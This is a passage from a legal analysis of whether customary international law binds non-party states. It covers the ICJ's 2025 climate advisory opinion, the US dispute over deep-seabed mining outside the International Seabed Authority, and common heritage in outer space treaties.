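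In paragraph 315, the Court applied this reasoning to non-parties. It said that customary obligations are the same for all states and exist whether or not a state has joined the treaties. A non-party may, in certain instances, fulfil its customary duties by cooperating with the treaty parties in a way equivalent to that of a party. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices conform to custom.

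Normally a state that alleges a breach has to prove it. If a court took paragraph 315 literally, a non-party that did not cooperate with the treaty parties would have to prove its own compliance, and would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. The Court cited no authority for this rule, and did not say whether the claimant would first have to produce some evidence of a breach. A later court might read the passage more mildly, as meaning only that a state acting alone is expected to explain its conduct.

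The passage already covers the United States, because the Court referred to any state that is not a party to "one or more" of the three climate treaties. From February 2027 the country will be outside all three. To meet the burden, it would have to show rules that cut emissions, supervision of private emitters, assessments of major projects and some continuing cooperation. An up-to-date emissions inventory would also be useful evidence. The climate laws of individual US states might help its case, because international law treats the acts of all a country's organs, including regional authorities, as its own. But the argument would be weaker if the federal government worked against those laws.

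Gehring goes further than the Court. He finds it difficult to see how a non-party can comply with customary law without participating fully in the climate regime, or at least cooperating closely with it. He may be right in practice, but under paragraph 315 a non-party may still prove that it complies by its own methods.

In 2025 the Court said that the customary duties of non-parties "find expression, at least in part" in practice that accords with the climate treaties. Some will see this as a way of imposing the treaties on states that rejected them, which would be contrary to the consent rule and to the Court's caution in *North Sea Continental Shelf* about inferring custom from treaty practice. The 2025 statement is compatible with that earlier caution if the Court used treaty practice only to work out the content of duties that already existed. A non-party does not, for instance, have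 to file the national climate plans that the Paris Agreement requires. But the closer the content of custom comes to that of the treaties, the less the consent rule protects non-parties. Papadaki welcomes this result because it closes a gap in protection between parties and non-parties.

In paragraph 315, the Court made no exception for persistent objectors. Gehring notes that the Court's findings contradict positions taken by the United States and Saudi Arabia, among others. Such opposition could exempt them only if it came before the rule formed. If the duty of prevention already covered the climate, they objected too late. If the Court extended the duty in 2025, a state that resisted the extension during the proceedings could argue that it objected in time. The Court understood its task as identifying existing obligations, which favours the first view, but the disagreement among governments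 gives the second some support.

### Who may complain of a breach

The Court held in paragraphs 439 to 443 that all states have a common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas, and that states therefore owe the customary duties to protect the climate to the international community as a whole (obligations *erga omnes*). Parties to a climate treaty owe their treaty duties to all the other parties (obligations *erga omnes partes*).

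Any state may invoke a non-party's responsibility for a breach of customary international law, even if the breach has not injured that state. An uninjured state may demand that the non-party stop the breach, promise not to repeat it and make reparation to the states it has injured, but may not claim reparation for itself. Only parties to the climate treaties may complain of a breach of those treaties. From 2027 the United States will therefore lose its right to hold other states to the Framework Convention, but other states will still be able to hold it responsible under customary law.

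An injured state can claim compensation, but it has to prove a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its loss. The Court said the claimant must first show that a particular event or trend, such as a series of floods, is due to climate change, and then how much of the damage is due to the state it is suing. Science can often help with the first step. The second is more difficult, though the Court noted that researchers can calculate each state's contribution to global emissions, and that an injured state may sue one wrongdoer without suing the rest. The wrongful act is a failure to act with diligence, not the emission of greenhouse gases in itself. Such a failure may include subsidising fossil fuels or granting licences to explore for them.

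The finding on custom is new. Urs (2025), in *Open the Floodgates*, explains that the Court had previously accepted claims by uninjured states only for breaches of treaties. Asada lists recent examples, including the cases that Canada and the Netherlands brought against Syria over torture and that South Africa brought against Israel over genocide, both in 2023. In each case, the Court provisionally accepted that the applicants could sue, and the states on both sides were parties to the relevant convention. Urs objects that the Court had justified such claims by interpreting the object and purpose of a particular treaty. Since there is no treaty to interpret under customary law, in her view the Court could not simply apply the same result there.

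Foster is more comfortable with the step, which she sees as confirming the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 48 does allow any state to invoke responsibility for a breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, so the Court had a respectable basis. Urs replies that the Court relied on the articles selectively. Under Article 42, a state is also injured if the breach of certain "interdependent" obligations radically changes the position of all the states to which they are owed. Urs argues that some breaches of duties to protect the atmosphere might qualify. Every state would then be an injured state, and the distinction between states that may claim reparation for themselves and those that may not would largely disappear. Asada lists the relationship between the two articles among the points the Commission needs to clarify.

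Papadaki points out that the Court can hear a case only against a state that has consented to its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Urs fears that the opinion will make other governments more reluctant to accept the Court's jurisdiction, because doing so now exposes them to claims from many more states. The Court did not discuss countermeasures in this passage, so outside litigation the opinion mainly strengthens diplomatic protest.

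### Removing common concern from the reasoning

Uhm (2025), in *The ICJ Gives 'Common Concern' Principle Legal Teeth*, counts eleven mentions of common concern in the opinion. Some are in quotations from the treaties. The best test of what the phrase contributed is to delete it from the important passages and see whether the conclusion still follows.

| Passage | What the Court used common concern for | What is left without it |
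|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 95, on the scope of the questions | To support a broad reading that includes emissions by private actors | The magnitude of the problem, which the Court also gave as a reason |
| Paragraph 285, on due diligence | To explain why states need to share technical knowledge | The scientific complexity of the problem, which the Court also gave as a reason |
| Paragraph 308, on cooperation | To introduce the statement that cooperation is a legal obligation | A customary duty that the Court had already based on other sources |
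| Paragraph 440, on custom | Nothing; it referred to "global common goods" and a common interest | The same conclusion |
| Paragraph 440, on the treaties | To show that the treaties protect an interest of all states | A weaker argument, based mainly on the need for a global response |

The phrase makes a substantial difference only in the last row. There the Court relied on the preambles of the Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement to conclude that each party owes its treaty duties to all the others. The preambles therefore helped decide who may complain about a breach. The finding does not affect non-parties, because they owe no duties under either treaty.

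The "common interest" behind the Court's finding on customary law is close to the idea of common concern, but the Court did not cite the common concern clauses at this point. It cited a comment by the International Law Commission that certain rules on common spaces, "in particular common heritage regimes", may produce obligations *erga omnes*. The Court rephrased this as a statement about global common goods and gave the climate system as its example, so if anything it borrowed from the law of shared places. Even if the two ideas were identical, the common interest would only explain why every state may complain about the breach of a duty that custom had already created.

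Paragraph 308 is the best evidence for a larger role for common concern. In its two sentences, the Court declared first that climate change is a common concern and then that cooperation is "a pressing need and a legal obligation". Uhm reads the first sentence as the reason for the second, and so concludes that the Court gave the principle concrete legal force. Since the duty to cooperate applies to all states, on her reading common concern would help to bind non-parties.

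The order of the opinion makes that reading difficult to accept. In paragraphs 140 to 142, the Court had already established that the duty was customary, without using the phrase, and it recalled that finding when it began discussing cooperation. Paragraph 308 comes at the end of that discussion. The opinion's formal conclusions list prevention and cooperation as customary duties and do not mention common concern. On a more modest view, the phrase helps to explain why a general duty to cooperate applies so strongly to the climate. That could matter in a borderline case, for example if a state claimed that its emissions policy was nobody else's business, but it would not give the state a new duty.

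### A breakthrough or a magician's hat?

Grech, in *The Common Concern of Humanity*, considers the opinion a breakthrough. He recalls that in 1990 Manfred Lachs, a judge of the Court, thought the concept had not yet become part of the law. Grech sorts later rulings into those that followed the logic of common concern without naming it, those that named it without drawing legal consequences, and those that made it part of their reasoning. He puts the Dutch Supreme Court's *Urgenda* judgment, which ordered the government to cut emissions, in the first group. The law of the sea tribunal's 2024 opinion belongs in the second, because the tribunal mentioned the phrase but treated it largely as context.

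Grech's main earlier example of the third group is *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in April 2024. An association of older Swiss women and four individuals complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court rejected the individuals' complaints because the four did not qualify as victims, but it allowed the association to sue and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. According to Grech, the court used common concern to expand standing and to interpret the state's obligations. That legal effect is more practical than anything in the World Court's opinion, but Switzerland was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and its duties came from that treaty.

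Grech believes that the World Court went further by making common concern a structural principle that links environmental law, human rights and general international law, but he concedes that the Court did not declare it a binding rule of custom. His strongest evidence, the passage on obligations *erga omnes partes*, concerns treaty parties. For non-parties, his argument is a prediction that later courts will turn the concept into a general principle.

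Urs criticizes the same passage. The Court dealt with the whole subject in five short paragraphs. She considers its citation of the International Law Commission misleading, because the Commission's members disagreed, during its work on the atmosphere, about whether states owe the duty to protect it *erga omnes*. The Court also did not repeat its earlier argument about the importance of the rights at stake. She suggests that if a common interest is enough to make an obligation *erga omnes*, a wide range of multilateral obligations would qualify.

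Urs describes the result with a line from Judge ad hoc Sur, who wrote of such obligations being "produced like a rabbit from a magician's hat". (A party to a case chooses a judge ad hoc to sit in that case only.) Sur wrote this before the climate proceedings and took no part in the 2025 opinion, so the line shows an older discomfort with the Court's method, not a judgment on those proceedings.

Judge Tladi, who joined the unanimous conclusions, criticised the same passage for a different reason in his declaration. As Gehring summarises it, the Court had attached extra consequences to breaches of obligations *erga omnes* in its 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory. Other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it, and must cooperate to end it. The International Law Commission reserves these consequences for serious breaches of peremptory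 norms. In 2025 the Court again found obligations *erga omnes* but left out the extra consequences, and Tladi complained that it did not explain why. If the 2024 reasoning applied to the climate, other governments might be barred from assisting a non-party's breach, for instance by financing new oil fields there, but the 2025 opinion does not support such a duty.

Other judges had doubts about how general the opinion was. Papadaki reports that Judge Yusuf accused the Court of extreme formalism because the General Assembly had wanted to know about the responsibility of states that harmed especially vulnerable ones, and the Court answered for states in general. Judge Nolte worried that the Court had not been clear enough about how difficult climate litigation is and might raise false hopes. Judge Tomka, writing about a different passage, on the continued statehood of countries that lose territory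 to the sea, suggested that brevity may have helped the judges agree unanimously. The same could well be true of the five paragraphs on obligations *erga omnes*.

Urs's criticism of the reasoning is persuasive, but it offers non-parties limited help. If a later court abandoned the *erga omnes* finding, a non-party would be safe from claims by uninjured states, but it would still have the customary duties of prevention and cooperation, and a state that it injured could still complain.

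### What has happened since

Vanuatu presented a draft resolution in January 2026 to put the opinion into practice. Newswav's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing* reports that negotiations changed the text significantly and that the United States, Russia and Iran tried to defeat it. On 20 May the General Assembly rejected two proposed amendments, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. It then adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The Assembly welcomed the opinion as authoritative. It also called for energy measures consistent with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and urged states to strengthen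 their cooperation, according to Maastricht University's *Taking the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change a Leap Forward*.

The resolution does not bind states either. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) nevertheless treats it as an affirmation by states of what they believe international law requires, and so as evidence of *opinio juris*. The vote is fairly good evidence of this because the resolution directly concerned legal obligations and nearly three-quarters of the UN's members supported it. But a vote commits a state to little, states had bargained hard over the text, and those that voted no include several large oil and gas producers, whose interests the rule specially affects.

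The United States' vote is a clearer objection than its notices of withdrawal, because it was public and concerned an opinion that sets out the customary duties. But it came ten months after the Court had described those duties as existing law. If the Court was right, the vote came too late to exempt the United States from them.

The International Law Commission has taken up the opinion quickly. Papadaki found references to it in the Commission's work on every topic in its current programme, including two reports from March 2026, one by Penelope Ridings on due diligence and one by Mārtiņš Paparinskis on compensation. Ridings's report is likely to matter more to states outside the treaties, because their duties consist largely of a standard of effort that the Court left quite general. Ridings concluded that the recent advisory opinions have clarified which factors a court should consider,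 but Papadaki is not convinced that the report establishes what those factors are.

Papadaki also reports that the opinion is being used in domestic practice, and Foster expects litigants to use the Court's criteria to challenge national climate policies. National courts could be a more promising route than the World Court because they do not depend on a government's consent to international jurisdiction. The prospects are poorer in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1900 decision in *The Paquete Habana*, US judges look to customary international law where there is no treaty and no controlling executive or legislative act, which gives a hostile administration considerable room to override that law.

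The Commission may eventually return to the question of who can complain. It has put Asada's proposal to study obligations *erga omnes* on its long-term programme, a list of topics it considers suitable for future work, but this does not mean that drafting has begun. If the Commission takes up the topic, it will have to decide whether a common interest is enough to make an obligation *erga omnes*, and governments will be able to comment on its answer, as they did on the atmosphere guidelines.

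## Does common heritage bind states outside the seabed treaty?

Common heritage has a firmer legal basis than common concern. The phrase "common heritage" appears in an operative article of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the articles that follow prohibit specific conduct and give an international body control over mining. If such a label can bind states that have not consented, it is most likely to do so on the deep seabed. The question has become practical because the United States, which never joined the convention, is considering a company's application to mine there under US law. No international court has decided whether international law allows such mining.

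### Pardo's proposal and the 1970 declaration

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned the General Assembly that technology would soon let the few states that could afford it mine the deep seabed. He proposed treating the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. Polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, attracted the most interest. According to *Common Heritage of Mankind* (Jain, 2025), Pardo would have preferred to cover the whole ocean, but he expected powerful states to refuse. He later complained that the idea had shrunk to "ugly little rocks lying in the darkest depths of all creation".

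A UN committee then debated what "common heritage" meant. According to Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*, delegates tried using Roman law's distinction between things that belong to no one and things that belong to everyone, but found it of little help. Some argued that the concept was too new to have any legal meaning. Others replied that "before their adoption, all legal concepts are devoid of legal content".

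The delegates also disagreed about whether a ban on claiming the seabed would stop states from mining it. Some pointed out that similar bans in the treaties on Antarctica and outer space did not rule out exploitation. Critics objected that, without an international regime, this reading would leave the minerals to the states that were able to take them. The current dispute with the United States is about much the same question.

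On 17 December 1970 the General Assembly adopted resolution 2749 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained. The Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources were the common heritage of mankind. It also declared that no state or person could appropriate the area or acquire rights there incompatible with "the international regime to be established". That wording did not settle what states could do before the regime existed, or what would happen to a state that later rejected it.

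### How the seabed regime works

Article 136 of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declares that the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or individual may appropriate any of it. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority acts. Article 137(3) adds that nobody may acquire rights in minerals from the Area except under the convention's rules, and that states must not recognise rights acquired in any other way.

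Article 153 gives the Authority control over all exploration and mining in the Area. A company can take part only if a state party to the convention sponsors it. The company submits a plan of work, a commission of legal and technical experts reviews it, and the Authority's 36-state Council decides whether to approve it. Applicants for nodule sites generally have to offer an area large enough for two mining operations. The Authority reserves half of it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own future mining arm.

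Every party to the convention automatically belongs to the Authority, which now has more than 170 members. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts. More than half are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. But the Authority has not authorised any mining, because its members are still negotiating the regulations. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the talks will continue into 2027.

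Several industrial states found the original terms unacceptable, above all the United States, which voted against the convention in 1982. They objected to compulsory transfers of mining technology, limits on production, and a future review conference that could have imposed amendments on states that disagreed. An implementing agreement of 1994 removed all three, strengthened the position of industrial states in the Council, and guaranteed the United States a seat if it joined. That guarantee still affects Council elections. In July 2026, members elected Italy on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States became a member, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

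Most of the industrial states joined after 1994. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

The main judicial guidance on the regime is a 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Council requested it because Nauru, a small Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared that it could not afford the liability if something went wrong. The Chamber said that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence to make sure that its contractor obeys the rules, which includes having adequate laws and enforcing them. A state that does so is not liable merely because the contractor causes damage. The Chamber applied the same standard to rich and poor sponsors, because otherwise companies might look for "sponsoring States of convenience", much as shipowners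 register vessels in countries with lax rules.

The 2011 opinion interprets a treaty, so most of it does not concern non-parties, but two passages could. The Chamber considered that the duty to assess environmental impacts was also customary law and might extend to the Area. It also suggested that any party might be able to claim compensation for damage there, because obligations to preserve the environment of the high seas and the Area are owed *erga omnes*. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of the climate in 2025.

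### Is the ban on appropriation custom?

Article 137 uses "no State", although many other articles use "States Parties". The broader wording suggests that the ban was meant to bind every state, but under the consent rule it applies to the United States only if it is also customary law.

Scholars disagree about whether the common heritage principle is part of customary law. Jain cites Rüdiger Wolfrum, who wrote in 2009 that it is, as far as it concerns the use of common spaces. Christopher Joyner considered the principle too indeterminate to qualify and found too little state practice and *opinio juris*. Much of this disagreement comes from treating common heritage as a single rule, when the phrase covers several rules that are easier to assess separately.

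| Possible customary rule | Evidence that it is custom | US position |
|---|---|---|
| No state may claim sovereignty over the Area | Strong: no state makes such a claim | Accepts it; the 1980 mining statute disclaims sovereignty and ownership |
| Nobody may take minerals outside an international regime | Disputed: wide treaty membership, but contrary laws and licences | Rejects it |
| Only the Authority may license mining, and benefits must be shared through it | Weak for non-parties: these rules depend on an institution that states join by consent | Rejects it |
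| Mining must not cause significant environmental harm | Strong: it follows from the general duty of prevention | Accepts the general duty |

The second row matters most. The United States accepts that it cannot own the seabed, but compares nodules to fish, which belong to the crew that catches them even though nobody owns the high seas. Kim Doster, a spokeswoman for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles mining applications, told Alberts and Alegría that exploration and recovery are "freedoms of the high seas subject to a duty of reasonable regard" for other states. Her statement repeats the wording of the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980.

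The comparison with fishing has a weakness, because a mining company, unlike a fishing boat, needs to keep others away from one patch of ocean for twenty years. It will not invest in a site that a competitor may enter. The 1980 statute deals with this by making licences exclusive only against other US citizens and the nationals of cooperating states, so on paper the United States claims no exclusive rights against the rest of the world. In practice, a large mining operation would still exclude others from the same nodules.

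Older treaty law does not settle the question either. The United States is a party to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which lists four freedoms (navigation, fishing, laying cables and pipelines, and overflight), but the list is not exhaustive. The International Law Commission, which prepared the text, left deep seabed mining off its list because the activity was not yet important enough in practice. The Commission neither forbade mining nor recognised a freedom to mine, so both supporters and opponents of the US view can cite its work.

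The best evidence for a customary ban on taking minerals is the support for resolution 2749 and the convention's near-universal membership. But the resolution could not create a rule by itself, and a state that applies to the Authority for a contract may simply be complying with the treaty. The history of the 1994 agreement also counts against such a ban. Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and others passed their own mining laws in the early 1980s, and most joined the convention only after its members had changed the terms. The practice of these states was especially important because they were the best able to mine, and it suggests that they saw the regime as an agreement they were free to decline.

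More recent practice is somewhat better evidence of custom. At the Authority's meetings in July 2026, members were divided about mining. Forty-six countries have called for a moratorium or pause, while others want to start soon. But Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that members unanimously reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate, and France and Spain were among those who said that unilateral mining would be outside international law. A state that says an outsider to the treaty is breaking the law is doing more than complying with the treaty itself. It must believe that some rule binds the outsider, which is what *opinio juris* requires. Most of these statements are recent, though, and some did not identify the rule.

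A few states once argued that common heritage was a peremptory norm, a rule that allows no exceptions. That status would override any US objection, however early. In 1979 Chile proposed that the convention should recognise common heritage as a peremptory norm, but the other negotiators did not agree. The negotiators settled for Article 311(6), under which the parties promise not to amend the basic principle in Article 136 or join any agreement that departs from it. As Jain points out, this is a promise between parties, and a treaty cannot create a peremptory norm by declaring one.

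### Has the United States objected persistently?

If a customary ban on taking minerals exists, the United States is exempt only as a persistent objector, meaning it must have objected clearly and repeatedly, starting before the rule formed. Its record of objecting is long but not perfectly consistent.

In 1969 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that called for a moratorium on seabed mining until states had agreed on a regime. A year later it voted for resolution 2749. Congress said in the 1980 statute that the United States had cast that vote expecting a future treaty to define common heritage, and it declared mining a high-seas freedom. The president repeated this view in a statement in March 1983, and NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984. Two are still active and belong to the defence company Lockheed Martin.

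Other states objected to the claim. In 1985 the commission preparing for the Authority's creation declared claims incompatible with the convention wholly illegal. This protest makes it hard to argue that the rest of the world accepted the US position, but it also shows that the United States had made its objection known, which helps its case.

Whether the rule binds the United States depends mainly on when it formed. If it had formed by the end of 1970, the United States had supported it and objected too late. But the 1970 resolution left the details to a future regime, so it is doubtful that a binding rule on mining formed then. If the rule formed only as states joined the convention after 1994, the United States objected in time.

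United States conduct from the 1990s onwards is a more serious difficulty, because it could be seen as dropping the objection. The United States signed the 1994 agreement and took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998, and presidents of both parties supported joining for many years afterwards. More probably, the United States was willing to accept the regime by treaty but did not concede that the regime already bound it. It never repealed the 1980 statute, although Congress had designed it as an interim measure, and it kept the remaining licences alive.

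The US signature may also have an effect, because a signatory has a limited duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Licensing mines outside the Authority could well breach that duty. The United States might answer that the duty has ended because its conduct since 2025 has made clear that it will not join, though it has not formally withdrawn its signature.

The United States has a reasonable claim to be a persistent objector to a ban on taking seabed minerals, and its claim is much stronger than the one it has on climate change. Persistent objector status would exempt it from the ban, but would not oblige other states to accept that its licences confer good title.

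### The dispute since 2025

In late March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its US subsidiary would apply to mine the international seabed under US law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, replied that any unilateral action "would constitute a violation of international law". In an April executive order, President Trump told agencies to speed up seabed mining permits in US and international waters. He also asked for a report on whether an international mechanism for sharing benefits was feasible, so the administration did not rule out every element of common heritage. The subsidiary filed its first applications a few days after the order.

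NOAA changed its regulations in January 2026 to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. The next day the subsidiary filed a combined application and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of this area overlaps sites where the subsidiary's sister companies in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority. At least half a dozen other companies have also applied to NOAA.

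The United States has not yet issued a commercial recovery permit, and nobody has begun commercial seabed mining anywhere. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide on its application by mid-December. NOAA will decide only whether to certify that the company has the money, technology and plans to proceed. If it does, it will still have to prepare an environmental impact statement and invite more public comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company expects the process to end in the first quarter of 2027.

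NOAA has already certified one exploration application from the company, apparently separate from the combined one. Conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September 2026, alleging that the agency withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The case concerns US procedure and is unlikely to settle whether international law allows US miners to exploit the seabed. The 1980 statute forbids licences that conflict with US treaty obligations or unreasonably interfere with other states' high-seas freedoms, but it does not mention common heritage as a rule of customary law.

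At the Authority's Council in July 2026, the United States, which attends as an observer, replied cautiously to its critics. It said that so far it had only announced that it had received applications, that this did not indicate any position on granting them, and that it welcomed comments from other countries. The United States did not withdraw its legal position, but its statement means that other states are still protesting against a plan.

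Later that month Carvalho proposed that the Assembly, in which all members sit, ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for another advisory opinion. Her draft questions were whether non-appropriation has become customary international law, and how far members must refuse to recognise claims to the Area or to minerals from it. The first question is awkward for the Authority because its Secretary-General had already said that unilateral mining would be illegal. The Authority's legal counsel said the questions were meant to identify issues without prejudging them.

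Russia supported the request and accused the United States of threatening the common heritage principle. China supported it in principle but wanted more direct questions, including whether a non-party breaks international law when it acts unilaterally in the Area and what the Authority and other states may do in response. China also has a commercial interest, because Chinese entities hold several of the Authority's exploration contracts.

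Most other members were more hesitant. Australia said it had not yet considered whether an opinion was necessary, the United Kingdom asked what needed clarification, and Brazil thought the draft was not mature enough. The Assembly postponed the matter to 2027 and asked Malta to coordinate work on the questions in the meantime. An opinion would not bind the United States, but if the Chamber found that non-appropriation was customary law, the US position would be much harder to defend. A finding that there was no such rule, or only a rule against claiming territory, would weaken the main argument against US licences.

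### Pressure through those inside the treaty

Members of the Authority can act without settling whether the United States is bound. Article 137(3) forbids them to recognise rights in minerals acquired outside the regime. This duty binds them because they consented to it, and they owe it to one another, so one party could complain if another ignored it. Parties can also bring disputes about these rules before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which has no jurisdiction over the United States.

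Suppose a US-licensed ship delivers nodules to a smelter in Japan, which is a party to the convention. The United States would regard the mining company as the owner, but under Article 137(3) Japan should not. If a buyer and the company fought over the cargo in a Japanese court, the company might be unable to prove good title, and banks and insurers would have to account for that risk. The example is realistic because The Metals Company has tested nodule processing at a Japanese smelter. PJ Media reports that the company is seeking existing processing plants abroad or new ones in the United States. Processing and selling everything in the United States would avoid much of the problem, but would probably narrow the company's choice of customers and partners.

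It is unclear whether non-recognition only requires governments and courts to treat the company's title as invalid, or also requires them to ban imports and stop their own firms from helping the company. This is why the draft questions for the Chamber covered the "legal nature, scope, and extent" of the duty. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, warned members not to use a request for an opinion as an excuse to delay national measures. It wants them to act under Article 137 and Article 139, which makes parties responsible for ensuring that their nationals' activities in the Area comply with the treaty. It also suggested that an opinion might consider a blacklist of companies.

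The Authority has more direct power over firms that hold its contracts. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into possible breaches by contractors, which came to focus on Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, the two subsidiaries of The Metals Company. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* attributes the inquiry largely to the parent company's attempt to mine under US law. If the Authority found a serious breach, it could suspend or end a contract, so a company that also seeks to mine under US law may lose its internationally recognised rights.

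NORI sued the Authority in June 2026 and asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. This case and a parallel one from the Tongan company were the Chamber's first contentious proceedings, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the Chamber refused to stop the inquiry but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give NORI the information it needs to answer the questions, as ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) explains. The Chamber has not yet ruled on the merits.

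Days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Many members insisted that this did not prejudge the inquiry, but Greenpeace had warned that other companies would see a lack of consequences as permission. Greenpeace also said that the US application drew directly on data NORI had collected under its contract with the Authority. The Council gave its experts until the end of its July 2027 session to give the contractors the relevant information, and NOAA may already have issued a permit by then.

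The reserved areas give developing countries more to lose. The Enterprise's interim head told the Council that US applications overlap with areas held for the Enterprise, and delegates put the overlap at about 80,000 square kilometres. If US companies removed the nodules, the Authority could still refuse to recognise their title, but it could not restore the site for a future mine. Non-recognition works best against companies that need foreign buyers or the Authority's contracts, and has little effect on others.

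### Environmental duties without the mining regime

Even if the United States is exempt from every common heritage rule on ownership, it still has environmental duties. In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that the convention's environmental rules are separable from its bargain over who may mine and who benefits. On this view, customary law requires a non-party that licenses mining in the Area to prevent harm, exercise due diligence and assess impacts beforehand. Mathlouthi bases this partly on the United States' own practice and its obligations under the 1958 High Seas Convention. The argument fits the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion, which applied the duty of prevention to areas beyond national jurisdiction.

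The convention also requires states to adopt pollution laws for seabed mining that are no less effective than international rules. Mathlouthi accepts that this treaty requirement does not bind the United States, but treats the Authority's standards as evidence of what due diligence requires under customary law. But the Authority has not finished its mining regulations, so its standards offer a non-party less guidance than they should. A US permit might then meet an incomplete international standard while the scientific risks remain poorly understood.

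These duties matter in practice because sediment from mining can drift well beyond a licensed site. Machines that collect nodules stir up the seabed, and ships return waste water to the sea. Suppose a plume from a US mine smothers the seabed in a neighbouring area that the Authority has assigned to another contractor. Regardless of who owned the nodules in the US area, the United States would have to show that it had assessed the risk and controlled its licensee properly. Even on its own theory of high-seas freedom, it would also have to show reasonable regard for the other operator. As with the climate, no international court would automatically have jurisdiction over a claim against it.

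### Common heritage in the biodiversity agreement

States applied common heritage again in the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, which they adopted in June 2023 and which entered into force on 17 January 2026. It covers marine genetic resources, such as material from deep-sea sponges and microbes that may be useful in medicine. Developing countries wanted these resources to be common heritage, while several industrial states preferred to apply the freedom of the high seas. The negotiators put both principles in the same article and left the legal consequences to the detailed rules.

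The rules for genetic material are much lighter than those for minerals. No state may claim sovereign rights over the resources, but a research team does not need a contract from an international authority. Parties must ensure that collectors notify a central platform in advance and that samples and data become available to others. Developed parties also pay into a fund to share benefits. The common heritage label therefore covers both strict licensing for nodules and a system mainly of notification and sharing for genetic material. This supports Joyner's complaint that common heritage is too indeterminate to be a single customary rule.

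The agreement is open to states outside the Law of the Sea Convention, and joining it does not affect their legal position towards that convention. The United States could therefore accept common heritage for genetic resources without accepting the seabed mining regime. It signed the agreement in September 2023 but has not ratified it, so the agreement does not require it to ensure that US research ships collecting deep-sea microbes notify anyone or share the results.

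## Does common heritage bind anyone in outer space?

Common heritage is a binding treaty rule on the Moon for only 17 states, none of them a major space power. Most states active in space have accepted only the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which uses the weaker phrase "province of all mankind". The Moon Agreement of 1979 has many of the same provisions but adds common heritage, so its small membership is good evidence that states thought the stronger label might harm their interests.

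### Two treaties for the same places

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which contains the "province of all mankind" clause, leaves all states free to explore and use space. Article II forbids national appropriation by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". Neither article mentions mining, so a government that favours it can call it a use that Article I permits, and an opponent can call it appropriation by use, which Article II forbids.

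A company cannot easily escape the ban by arguing that it applies only to governments. Under Article VI, states are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them.

The requirement in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty that the exploration and use of space benefit all countries has proved weak. Developing countries spent years trying to give it more content, but the declaration the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1996 left each state free to decide how, and on what terms, it cooperates with others in space.

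The Moon Agreement applies to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system except the Earth. It repeats the "province" phrase for exploration and use, and Article 11 then declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Marboe (2016) notes in *The Views of State Parties to the Moon Agreement* that the article also prevents states, organisations, companies and individuals from owning the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place". The ban covers ice in the ground but arguably not ice that a company has extracted, which is how US negotiators understood the text.

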